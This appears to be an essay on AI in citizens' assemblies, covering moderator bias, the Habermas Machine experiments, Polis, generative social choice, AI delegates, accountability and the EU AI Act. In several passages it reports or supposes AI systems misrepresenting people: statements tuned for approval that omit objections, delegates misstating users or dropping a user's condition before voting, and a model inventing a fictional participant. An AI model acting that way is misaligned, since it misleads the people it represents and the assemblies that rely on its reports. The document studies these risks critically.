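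Spada and Vreeland's remedies for bias in human moderators include assigning moderators at random, so that their biases counterbalance each other, and pairing moderators who hold opposing views. Both depend on moderators differing from each other. If one model moderates every group, random assignment achieves nothing, and two copies of the model are unlikely to disagree unless someone instructs them to.

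The model would not necessarily do worse than people. The comparison assumes that the model's bias comes from the same range as theirs, but the model's may be much smaller. If it is below 2.9 points, the model typically does less damage than even 12 independent people. Organisers can also run a model through the same discussion many times before the assembly meets, which they cannot do with a person.

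A model's bias may also vary with the conversation. If the model tends to summarise the first speaker's view most fully, it will favour different sides in different groups, and some of the bias will cancel out across them. The groups would then differ from one another again, but because they all had the same moderator, organisers could easily wrongly attribute the differences to the members' own opinions.

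## Influence through drafting the group's statement

After the discussion, someone has to write down the group's view. Members can reject or amend a draft, but they cannot compare it with alternatives that were never written. The drafter therefore has a large say in which points count as common ground, how firmly they are worded and which objections are included.

In the Snohomish County debate over a 5% or 15% limit on AI errors, a drafter looking for wide support could have written that the county should stop using systems with "unacceptable" error rates. Nearly everyone would probably have voted for that, but because the statement set no number, the county could have kept using any system it liked.

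### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known attempt to have a language model draft a group's statement is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

A typical group has five members, who never talk to each other. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, every member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion. One language model reads the opinions and writes many candidate statements. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank them. The software then runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.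 A popular compromise therefore cannot lose just because the first model wrote several versions of it.

Members then rank the best candidates themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each member privately criticises it, and the machine writes new candidates based on the opinions, the first winner and the criticisms. Members rank these too, then choose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. A round takes about 15 minutes.

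Members choose only among the drafts that a simulated election selects, and the reward model predicts each member's vote in that election. If it predicts a member's vote wrongly, she may never see the statement she would have liked best.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They randomly chose one person in each group as the mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a generous bonus for each one the group liked best. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

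This is a modest lead at a writing task, and the human mediators were amateurs who could not revise their statements in response to criticism. The machine's greater advantage may be speed, since it needed seconds and people needed several minutes.

The paper's summary reports better "perceived fairness" for the machine, but the detailed results are more mixed. A panel of 155 outsiders found its statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

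Members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. They might have done so only because they had put work into criticising the first. To rule this out, the researchers gave another 245 people machine-written revisions, some based on the criticisms and some produced without them. These groups ranked the revisions based on the criticisms higher.

Members' opinions also converged. Agreement, measured as the share of members on the larger side of a question minus the share on the smaller side, rose by about eight points on average. A group split four to one, for example, scores 60 points. In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not change. This suggests that the statements caused the convergence, but the researchers recruited these groups separately and did not assign people to them at random,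 which weakens the comparison. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

In two thirds of rounds, members reported that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. They may have learned from the others or adopted a fluent text as their own, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

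### Whose views the statements contained

To measure the influence of minorities, the researchers used software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers, and placed each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then modelled the position of the group statement as

S = wm + (1 − w)M

where m is the position of the minority, M the position of the majority and w the weight of the minority. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism gave them somewhat more than their share. In a group of seven that splits five to two, the minority is also 29%. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at 0, criticism would move the text from about 0.71 to 0.64.

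These positions are approximate, explaining only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own stance. They also show little about people's reasons. A statement could move towards the minority by adding "with caution" and still omit the argument that made the minority cautious. Jarrett and colleagues, however, thought that a related mediator tended to disregard criticisms that differed from the rest. Both observations could be right if criticism gives influence to minorities of two or more but not to lone objectors, though this is a guess.

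Despite the extra weight, opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and minorities in 20% to 26%.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023, 200 people who resembled the British population took part in a virtual assembly of three one-hour sessions, with no expert hearings. Every group discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, opinions tended to move in the same direction across the groups.

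| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker. Opinions on Brexit did not move at all.

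The same machine mediated every group, so a bias in the machine could also have pushed them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements more often favoured a position also moved further towards it. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.152) and concluded that bias did not explain the shifts. That conclusion is too firm because the test, like the comparison of discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe, could miss a bias that was the same in every group. It could also miss statements that took a middle position but gave one side better arguments. Repeating the same nine questions with human mediators or a different model would have been more informative.

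The machine ran on Chinchilla, a model that was already old in 2024. It still outperformed the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro working from instructions alone, probably because the researchers had trained it on people's rankings. Today's models are much stronger, so the 56% is a baseline rather than a current estimate of what a model can do.

### Agreement without conversation

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that members of these groups never argue with each other. They act four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and the software does the rest. In deliberative theory, people work out what they want by giving reasons that others can challenge. According to Palomo Hernández, the machine instead takes people's preferences as given and searches for a text that satisfies them. It also treats agreement as necessary, although Habermas only required people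 to be open to it. A group that discovers it cannot agree may have deliberated well, but the machine has no way to end a discussion in disagreement.

Henrik Skaug Sætra adds in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the experiments did not measure trust, empathy or respect among members. Sætra also worries that people who think the machine is neutral will read its statements less critically.

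There are replies to some of these concerns. Members did change their minds, so the process did more than add up fixed preferences. Private writing also spares people the interruptions and unequal speaking time of many live discussions. Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement can report a range of opinions, and that members may accept it as a basis for further discussion without sharing every view in it.

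However, the drafter has more power when members write privately. In a live discussion, if the moderator garbles a member's objection, she can correct it in front of everyone. Members of a Habermas Machine group know each other's reasons only from the machine's version. A member who sees that the draft misstates her objection can send a correction only to the machine.

Flechtner raises the different problem that people can like a statement without sharing any of the reasoning behind it. Suppose every member of a group approves the sentence "The county should use AI carefully in emergency services". Some expect it to speed up calls, while others take "carefully" to mean "almost never". They would disagree as soon as the county proposed a particular tool. Flechtner calls the Habermas Machine's results "underdetermined" rather than wrong, because members may have reasoned their way to common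 ground or the model may have found wording that everyone could tolerate. Measuring the DRI before and after could help show which happened.

Some evidence supports Tessler and colleagues. Members who endorsed the final statement more strongly had also moved further towards the others' initial positions, so approval seems to have involved more than liking the wording. But this is a correlation, and people can move towards others without understanding their reasons. Flechtner's doubt that models can predict people's rankings is less convincing here. It rests on tests of off-the-shelf models, but the Habermas Machine's reward model was specially trained. Members also ranked the final candidates themselves.

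A system trained to win approval may learn to leave out anything that would lower approval. Habermolt's statements were representative but vague, which is consistent with this worry. Outside judges found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than the human ones, which gives some reassurance, but only for groups of about five.

### The developers' assessment

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler and others, 2026) returns to these problems using a trilemma from James Fishkin, the inventor of the Deliberative Poll. Fishkin argued that broad participation, political equality and good deliberation are hard to achieve together. A referendum offers participation and equality, while an assembly offers equality and deliberation.

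On equality, they accept that the reward model could be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting members see and correct the model's predictions. The voting rule is easier to inspect, and organisers could change it to give minorities more weight.

They warn that a single statement drawn from a thousand opinions might be short and bland, and that people would struggle to check whether the model had invented some of the opinions behind it. They propose working in stages, with a thousand residents split into 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The model would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and then among the ten clusters. Members could inspect the statements at every stage, but each stage could also leave out views. If one person at every table holds a view and every table's statement omits it, the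 view of 100 people is lost in the first stage, and the later stages have no record of it.

Staged mediation also does not reduce each participant's work. Low and colleagues note that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Habermolt gives that work to agents, which may misrepresent their users.

The developers acknowledge the most limitations on the quality of deliberation. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so they would combine it with expert evidence or have a human moderator edit its drafts. They do not know whether good proposals require the trust that people build face to face, or whether people would write honestly if the result had political consequences. A member could exaggerate her opinion to pull the group's statement towards her view.

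This answers Palomo Hernández's main objection if the assembly uses the machine alongside discussion among its members, who could then challenge the draft together before voting on it. The objection still holds if organisers use the machine to replace the discussion.

### Several statements or a map

Two other methods avoid forcing a group's views into one statement. Suppose seven members discuss whether software should suggest questions to 911 operators. Five are in favour, and two are against because they think it will delay calls. All seven want operators to be able to switch it off. The methods might produce the following:

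| Method | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | "Operators may use the software if they can switch it off, and the county should check whether it delays calls." |
| Generative social choice, with four statements | Three statements in favour, with different reasons or conditions, and one against |
| Polis | Two opinion groups, the statements that divide them, and the statements that both support |

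All seven might approve the first text, but the county would not learn from it that two of them opposed the software.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a method that produces a set of statements, each representing a roughly equal share of the members. A language model writes the statements and predicts how well each would suit each member. If there are n members and k statements, and a group of at least n/k members would all rate the same statement at a given level or higher, the method guarantees that at least one of them is assigned a statement that he or she rates at that level or higher.

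With two statements, n/k is 3.5, so the guarantee covers only groups of four or more, and both statements could favour the software. With three, a group still needs three members. With four, n/k is 1.75, so the guarantee covers the two opponents. If both fully agree with "Do not use the software", the set must include a statement that suits at least one of them equally well. Whoever chooses the number of statements therefore decides how small a minority can be and still be covered by the guarantee.

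Listing the opponents' view next to a single statement from the majority could make the two sides look equal. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) addresses this by dividing a limit on total length among the participants. With a limit of 140 words, the two opponents could claim a statement of up to 40 words, and the other five would have 100.

Fish and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model writes the best possible statements and predicts preferences perfectly. Boehmer and colleagues proved a weaker version that allows for errors and becomes looser as the errors grow. In tests on drug reviews and a Polis discussion, their system was more proportional than four simpler methods and satisfied users better.

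In a pilot on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues condensed the views of 100 Americans into five statements and matched each statement to a fifth of a new sample of 100. Of the people in the new sample, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. But these ratings are for the statement matched to each person, so they do not show whether people would accept all five as a fair picture of public opinion. An assembly that has to recommend one policy would still need to choose among the statements.

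### How Polis finds common ground

Polis is an online platform where participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Taiwan used it to deliberate on the regulation of Uber. In 2022 Austria ran five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people alongside its national climate assembly.

The software sorts people with similar voting patterns into opinion groups and looks for statements that all the groups support. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain, it first estimates the probability that someone in a group agrees with a statement:

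P = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate close to one half when few people have voted. Multiplying the estimates for all the groups gives the statement's consensus score. Polis is meant for much larger crowds, but seven people are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Statement | Agree among the five | Agree among the two | Total support | Consensus score |
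|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the software | 5 | 0 | 71% | 6/7 × 1/4 = 0.21 |
| Publish monthly figures on delays | 3 | 2 | 71% | 4/7 × 3/4 = 0.43 |
| Let operators switch it off | 5 | 2 | 100% | 6/7 × 3/4 = 0.64 |

The first two statements have the same total support, but the second scores twice as high because it has a majority in both groups. Multiplication prevents a large group from outvoting a small one.

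Nobody drafts a compromise on Polis, and participants' words stay as they wrote them, but organisers and developers still shape the result. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Organisers write the opening statements, decide which new ones to accept and choose whom to invite. The developers limited the number of opinion groups to between two and five, although reports and news stories often present the number of groups as a finding about the public. Participants had access to fewer than half of the statements. Gelauff could not reproduce the exported groups from the votes, partly because the software builds each new grouping on the previous one, and advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed.

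Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis.

### Minority views in summaries of public input

Governments and assemblies that invite thousands of comments usually want a summary, and language models are an obvious choice to write it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten public questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and judged summaries, and the researchers used those judgments to train a model that scored, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each opinion.

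To study minorities more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 further opinions on each of two questions, tariffs and the effect of AI on people's lives. Participants who said they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans got lower scores than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers used software to find opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps.

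The two definitions of a minority identified largely different people, with an overlap below 10%. Many people who felt alone in their view had written something common but hesitant, for example that they were unsure what tariffs would do. People who had written something unusual often did not know it was unusual, including one who argued that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. Summaries thus seem to leave out both hesitation and rare reasons.

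The gaps are small, and a proportional summary should give rare reasons less space. The scoring model is also imperfect. Its scores correlated with human judgments at about 0.48, though the best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recommends that people check summaries passage by passage, partly because models acting as judges tend to overrate other models' answers. Still, the gaps point in the same direction for nearly all the models, so switching models would probably not remove them. They also matter more in deliberation than in an opinion poll, because a reason that only one person has thought of may change the others' minds.

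Models omit more when they write policy comments themselves. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written feedback on proposed US regulations with comments from companies, law firms, unions and individuals. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. These figures suggest what a drafter might leave out when it fills gaps in its own words, but because the models weren't summarizing, they don't show what a model would cut from a text that contained people's experiences. In Snohomish County, a drafter could have left out a resident's account of an emergency call that went wrong.

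## Authorisation, responsibility and the value of taking part in person

Better models may misquote people less and leave out fewer of their objections. But even if an AI delegate never misquoted its principal and always voted as she would have, she could still ask who gave it the right to speak for her, who would be responsible for what it did, and whether she had lost anything by not taking part in person.

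### The right to speak for someone

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished authorisation from accountability. Authorisation gives someone the right to act for other people, who are then bound by what that person does. Accountability means that the representative has to answer for those actions afterwards. Pitkin thought that neither was enough, because a properly elected politician who will face the voters again may still do nothing for them in the meantime. She thought representatives also have to act in people's interests and respond to their wishes.

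A delegate might represent its principal's wishes perfectly and still lack authorisation and accountability. A Habermolt agent, for example, may speak in a debate its user has not heard of. The design allows this because Low and colleagues see limited human attention as the main constraint on deliberation and want their agents to demand less of it.

A broad mandate can be acceptable. People who sign a power of attorney don't approve every transaction, and voters elect representatives without knowing which bills will come up. But a power of attorney usually specifies what it covers, and the person who gave it can withdraw it. A resident could set similar limits on a delegate, such as letting it speak about transport but not policing, for one year, and raise arguments but not vote. Any mandate to vote should be narrower than the mandate to speak, because members can ignore a bad argument but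 have to count a vote.

Accountability is harder to arrange, since a principal can object only to what she knows about, and few Habermolt users corrected their agents. Organisers could count a delegate's vote only if the principal confirmed it within a few days. That would take her some time, but much less than three weekends.

The human members of an assembly also lack a mandate. The 29 people who met in Snohomish County resembled its population, but the other residents did not choose them and could not remove them. Defenders of assemblies usually reply that members speak only for themselves. An AI delegate makes a stronger claim, because it attributes a view to a particular absent person, and it needs her permission to do so.

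### Delegates for people nobody asked

In *The Empty Chair*, a language model invented a small business owner for a student assembly. The invented owner had no principal, because no real business owner had authorised it or could dismiss it.

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer offer a possible defence in "Discursive Representation" (2008), arguing that an assembly can represent discourses as well as people. By a discourse they mean a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own assumptions and concerns. One person may draw on several, as when a nurse thinks about emergency call software as a health worker, a patient and a taxpayer. They proposed a "Chamber of Discourses", with each member chosen for expressing a particular discourse well. A member stays accountable by continuing to speak in terms that make sense to others who share the discourse, even after changing position.

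On this view, a model that sets out the worries of small businesses needs no mandate, because it represents a way of thinking and members can judge the arguments for themselves. This is a good defence of letting a model add arguments, but it does not justify giving the model a vote, because there is no obvious number of votes that a way of thinking should get. Flechtner's agents, for instance, got one seat per cluster of assembly members, whatever the cluster's size.

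Dryzek and Niemeyer also wanted researchers to identify discourses by studying real people, and they envisaged representatives as people who held the views they expressed. A business owner invented by a model meets neither condition. Organisers could avoid overclaiming by presenting the model's output as "arguments a business owner might make", without a name or a life story.

### Who answers for a misstatement

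Real delegates make mistakes. Suppose a Snohomish resident tells the interviewing model that she distrusts AI in emergency services but could accept it if operators were able to switch it off. The model records only her distrust. Her delegate tells the assembly that she opposes the software. It then votes against a proposal to allow the software with an off switch, and the proposal fails by one vote.

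| Party | What it could have known | What it could have prevented | What it could put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident | What she meant, but not what the delegate said unless she checked | The wrong vote, if someone had asked her to confirm it | Her notes, for later debates |
| The organiser | That delegates were voting and the result was close | Votes without confirmation | The result, by holding the vote again |
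| The platform | That the notes left out part of the interview | The omission, by checking notes against transcripts | The same fault in other users' notes |
| The model's developer | That its models sometimes drop conditions when they summarise | Some of these omissions, through training and testing | The next version of the model, probably too late for this assembly |

No one listed in the table had both full knowledge and the power to fix the result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. The developer can blame the platform's instructions, the platform can point out that the resident could have edited her notes, and the organiser can say it bought the system in good faith. The case against the resident is the weakest, because the system's main attraction was that she would not have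 to follow the debate.

The organiser is the most sensible party to answer to the members and the public, since it decided to admit delegates and only it can repeat the vote. Its contract could require the platform to keep the interviews, notes and instructions, record the exact version of the model, and report errors. But many organisers, as Weinberg warns, lack the capacity to check the system they would be answering for.

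When a human member misrepresents a neighbour, the others can question her, she may feel ashamed, and the organisers can replace her. Members can question a model too, but its answer is newly generated and may not describe what caused the original statement. The stored notes and instructions are better evidence of the cause. Replacing a model is easy but affects every delegate that runs on it, including those that were doing well.

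A model has no clear equivalent of shame. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) uses Gillian Stamp's term "felt accountability" for the sense of depending on the people one works with. A member who spends three weekends beside someone whose job is at stake has a personal reason to speak carefully. The closest thing for a model is probably its developer's fear of bad publicity, and a small local assembly is unlikely to cause any.

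Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, add that scale makes the lack of accountability worse. A person summarising public comments reads only some of them, but a single model's bias can affect every summary. They would therefore hold models to a higher standard than people, especially since developers can change a model directly.

### A few companies behind many delegates

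If thousands of delegates ran on a handful of models, the developers of those models could affect how all the delegates spoke, even without intending to. An update between an assembly's second and third weekends could make delegates more cautious or more agreeable without the principals or organisers noticing. Developers can also withdraw a model or forbid political uses of it.

Some companies that make these models would have a commercial interest in an assembly's outcome. The Snohomish assembly, for example, was writing policy on a county's use of AI, which is a market for them. There is no evidence that any developer has steered an assembly, but an organiser would not accept a human moderator employed by a company with such an interest, at least not without telling the members.

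Much of the research has similar ties to technology companies. Lazar and Manuali note that large technology companies funded many of the projects they review. Some critics dismiss these projects as "democracy-washing", but Lazar and Manuali judge them on their merits. Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine and tests AI facilitators. Jorim Theuns, one of Chwalisz's co-authors, heads Dembrane, which makes several of the tools their paper presents as helpful.

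Chwalisz and colleagues want governments to invest in "civic AI" that spreads power instead of concentrating it. Models that anyone can download partly meet this aim, because an organiser can run one on its own computers, keep the same version throughout the assembly and let outsiders test it. But downloading a model does not remove the leanings that its developer trained into it, and if every assembly chose the same model, they would all share its errors.

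### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law relevant to these questions, though it does not apply to a county assembly in Washington state. Its rules take effect in stages.

| Rule | Applies from | Likely effect on an assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and deception by AI | February 2025 | Covers extreme cases |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Members must know that a delegate, adviser or moderator is a model |
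| Duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Software can detect generated text, but members may not see the mark |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence elections | 2 December 2027 | Probably none, unless the assembly is linked to an election or referendum |

The first date comes from the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, and the last two come from the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules this year but left the duty to disclose AI interactions in place.

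That duty, in Article 50 of the Act, gives members less information than they need. They must be told that a speaker is a model, unless it is obvious, but not whose side it has been instructed to argue or how many other delegates run on the same model. Article 50 also requires AI-written text to be labelled if it informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. An assembly's final report would probably be exempt once people had checked and approved it, even if a model wrote every draft.

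The high-risk category covers systems meant to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Their providers will have to manage risks, control data quality and allow for human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system belongs in the category only if its provider intends it to influence voting and people see its output directly. Its actual effect does not matter, so a neutral moderator would fall outside the category even if it accidentally moved votes by ten points.

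The EU AI Act classes AI systems meant to influence elections or referendums as high-risk, but an assembly's vote on recommendations is neither. Recital 62 links this category to the right to vote in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and assembly members are not exercising that right. The classification is harder when an assembly leads to a referendum, as Ireland's assembly on abortion did. A campaign's chatbot that argued with assembly members might count as high-risk if the campaign also meant it to sway the later vote.

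The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of what its category covers. The category includes chatbots that persuade voters to support a candidate or policy and tools that match voters with parties, but excludes software that only counts ballots. None of the examples involves a citizens' assembly. Systems that classify emergency calls fall under a separate high-risk category, so in Europe some of the software the Snohomish members debated could face stricter rules than an AI moderator for the debate.

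It is also unclear how the draft guidelines apply to general-purpose chatbots, which members may consult on their own phones. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), points out that a chatbot with no safeguard against answering election questions might count as a voter advice tool under the draft. EPD wants the Commission to specify which safeguards are enough. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

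Other laws help with parts of the problem. EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive data and gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. A European resident could therefore make a platform correct her notes, but this would not restore the lost vote. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for misstated opinions.

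International guidance is more general. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires the states that join it to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely, but lets each state choose how. Under the OECD's 2020 principles for deliberative processes, public authorities should respond to an assembly's recommendations, but the principles predate chatbots such as ChatGPT.

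None of these instruments contains rules on whether a model may hold a seat or vote in an assembly, what mandate a delegate needs, or who has to repeat a vote that a delegate got wrong, so for now organisers have to write these rules themselves.

### What people gain by deliberating

Even if a delegate had a clear mandate and an organiser responsible for it, its principal would still not take part in person. Lazar and Manuali judge uses of language models by six democratic values: equality, authorisation, participation, conciliation, transformation and collective intelligence. Participation means that taking part in politics is good in itself. Conciliation means that the losers have reason to accept the result, and transformation means that people change their preferences by dealing with one another.

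Lazar and Manuali accept that AI agents might one day follow people's wishes more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. They still object to delegates, because people don't develop civic virtue by handing politics over to a machine. Existing delegates also extrapolate from what a person said at the start. Repeated interviews could solve that problem, but the person would still miss the experience of talking to an opponent, seeing the issue from the opponent's side and conceding some points. An assembly without people arguing in person might also miss information and new proposals that only come up when opponents challenge each other.

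Their objection about conciliation is less convincing when applied to delegates. They argue that losers cannot be expected to accept a decision they have no way to inspect. That is a problem when a model writes the group's conclusion. But if delegates vote and the organiser counts the votes, anyone can check the count. Outsiders can't see why each delegate voted as it did, but they can't see people's reasons in a secret ballot either. The remaining difference is that a person who votes herself knows that the vote was her own, while a principal may have to trust that her delegate's vote was hers.

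Lazar and Manuali also say that deliberation suffers less from a shortage of moderators than from people's unwillingness to spend the time. This supports the case for delegates, which are meant to solve that problem. A good delegate could help if the purpose of deliberation is to produce a recommendation that reflects everyone's views, but if deliberation is also meant to change the people who take part, a delegate can't go through that change for them.

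Chwalisz and colleagues take the second view. They compare the abilities that deliberation requires to muscles, which grow with practice and weaken without it. They identify seven of these abilities and distinguish uses of AI that do the work for people from uses that help people do it.

| Capacity | What it involves | AI that replaces it | AI that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Examining one's own values and beliefs | Guesses a member's position from her age and background | Asks her to put her values into words |
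| Reasoning | Weighing evidence and expertise | Presents ready-made conclusions | Turns a long briefing into audio or video |
| Dialogue | Listening, responding and giving reasons | Writes a member's contribution for her | Translates the discussion live |
| Vulnerability | Sharing feelings and tolerating conflict | Softens harsh language | Points out an objection the group has ignored |
| Collaboration | Reaching a shared judgement | Hands the group a finished summary | Offers a rough summary for members to revise |
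| Imagination | Picturing alternatives clearly enough to discuss them | Supplies the possible futures | Finds out what others have tried |
| Facilitation | Guiding a small group fairly | Decides who speaks and when | Takes notes so that a human moderator can watch the group |

The distinction comes from the scientist David Krakauer. People who learn arithmetic on an abacus can still do it without one, so the abacus has strengthened their ability. If an ability declines once a tool is gone, the tool was competing with it. Chwalisz and colleagues conclude that AI delegates give their principals no practice in any of the seven capacities.

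Their evidence is still thin, and they acknowledge that researchers have not applied Krakauer's test to many of these tools. They cite a 2026 study in which people who used AI for ten minutes on maths and reading tasks did worse once it was taken away. But those were individual exercises, and nobody appears to have compared members' abilities after assemblies with and without AI. Practitioners' experience offers some support. One facilitator called sorting ideas into themes "the heart of the process", and others noticed that energy in the room dropped when software did the sorting.

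Chwalisz and colleagues accept some automation. They think transcription and translation deprive members of almost no practice, while a first-draft summary deprives them of some but may be worth it. In Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg, an assembly of 40 people deliberated in seven languages. Dembrane's software gave each member an end-of-day summary in their own language, after a facilitator had reviewed it. Without these summaries, the members would have had much less in common to discuss.

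The argument about lost practice applies mainly to people who would otherwise have taken part, since a resident who was never going to get a seat loses no practice by sending a delegate. People do lose practice if delegates take their seats, or if governments use delegates as a reason to hold fewer assemblies. Members may lose something too, because the time they spend trying to persuade a delegate does nothing to change the person it represents.

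### A model that prepares people to speak

Language models can also help people deliberate without taking their place. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) points out that most AI tools for democracy infer people's preferences and are not designed to transform them. It proposes "AI Reflectors" to help people examine their own views.

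Researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT tested this idea in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot, some wrote down their thoughts alone and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the writing exercise both covered what people thought, what they knew or only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The groups then discussed the policy by text without the chatbot.

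A language model scored each relevant message for qualities such as justification, respect for counterarguments and efforts to find consensus. The table gives the differences between conditions as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and no reflection | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot and writing alone | 0.27 | 0.30 |
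| Writing alone and no reflection | No detectable difference | 0.08 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median group that had watched the video. Groups whose members already agreed showed no benefit, but there were only 88 of them. People who had talked to the chatbot also reported more empathy for opponents than those who had written alone, and said they understood opponents' reasons better.

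The main weakness in the scoring is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and judged the messages, so it may have favoured the style of argument it had encouraged. A comparison with another Google model's scores and a human check of 108 messages both supported its scores. But the agents that talked only to themselves showed that well-argued messages do not guarantee that members listen to each other.

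The chatbot does not seem to have pushed people towards one side. In all three conditions, opinions shifted by about the same total amount (0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale) and in the same average direction. This is better evidence than most studies of AI moderators offer, because the comparison group had no contact with a model. The chatbot could still have influenced different people in opposite directions. The timing of the shifts clearly differed, with 30% of people changing their rating while talking to the chatbot, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video.

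The improvement also passed a weak version of Krakauer's test, since it lasted into a discussion without the chatbot. But that discussion came only minutes later. To find out whether the chatbot built a lasting ability, researchers would have to bring people back weeks later to discuss a different topic without it.

It is also unclear which questions help. People who wrote alone ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who watched the video, which fits the theory that people who reason alone tend to collect arguments for their own side. But *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Enríquez in which a chatbot made people less extreme by asking for arguments for their position.

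A reflection tool can also put words in people's mouths. Plural Reality's Cartographer, used in assemblies in Japan, asks members what they think after an expert speaks, then shows the results on a screen at each table before the discussion. Shutaro Aoyama, one of its developers, warns that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries can shape what people think. He calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX", meaning a pleasant tool that writes a coherent view for someone and presents it as their own. An AI delegate's interview carries the same risk, but a person who has used a reflection tool still joins the discussion in person and can say something different.

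### Whether the public accepts it

Public opinion seems to depend on whether people are judging an idea or a system they have tried. The Germans who were wary of AI-run deliberation were judging an idea. People who had used AI delegates or facilitators in experiments were more favourable. In Finland, automated moderation was the least popular kind, but most people who tried it were still satisfied. These participants had all agreed to join a study, so they may have been less sceptical than the public.

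Chwalisz and colleagues describe a growing backlash against AI in Europe and North America, and warn that distrust of a tool could spread to the whole assembly. They compare it to electronic voting, which is technically possible but has been held back by a lack of trust. If delegates could vote, the views of people on the losing side would matter most, but none of these studies asked people whether they would accept losing a binding decision because of delegates' votes.

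Distrust can also change who volunteers. Suppose half of the residents invited to an assembly distrust AI, and 4% of each group would normally volunteer. If using AI cuts the rate to 2% among those who distrust it, they will make up a third of the volunteers instead of half. An assembly on AI policy would then underrepresent the residents most likely to want strict rules. Organisers could correct for this by asking volunteers about their attitude to AI and balancing the membership on it, as they already do for age and gender.

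## Testing and limiting a model's influence

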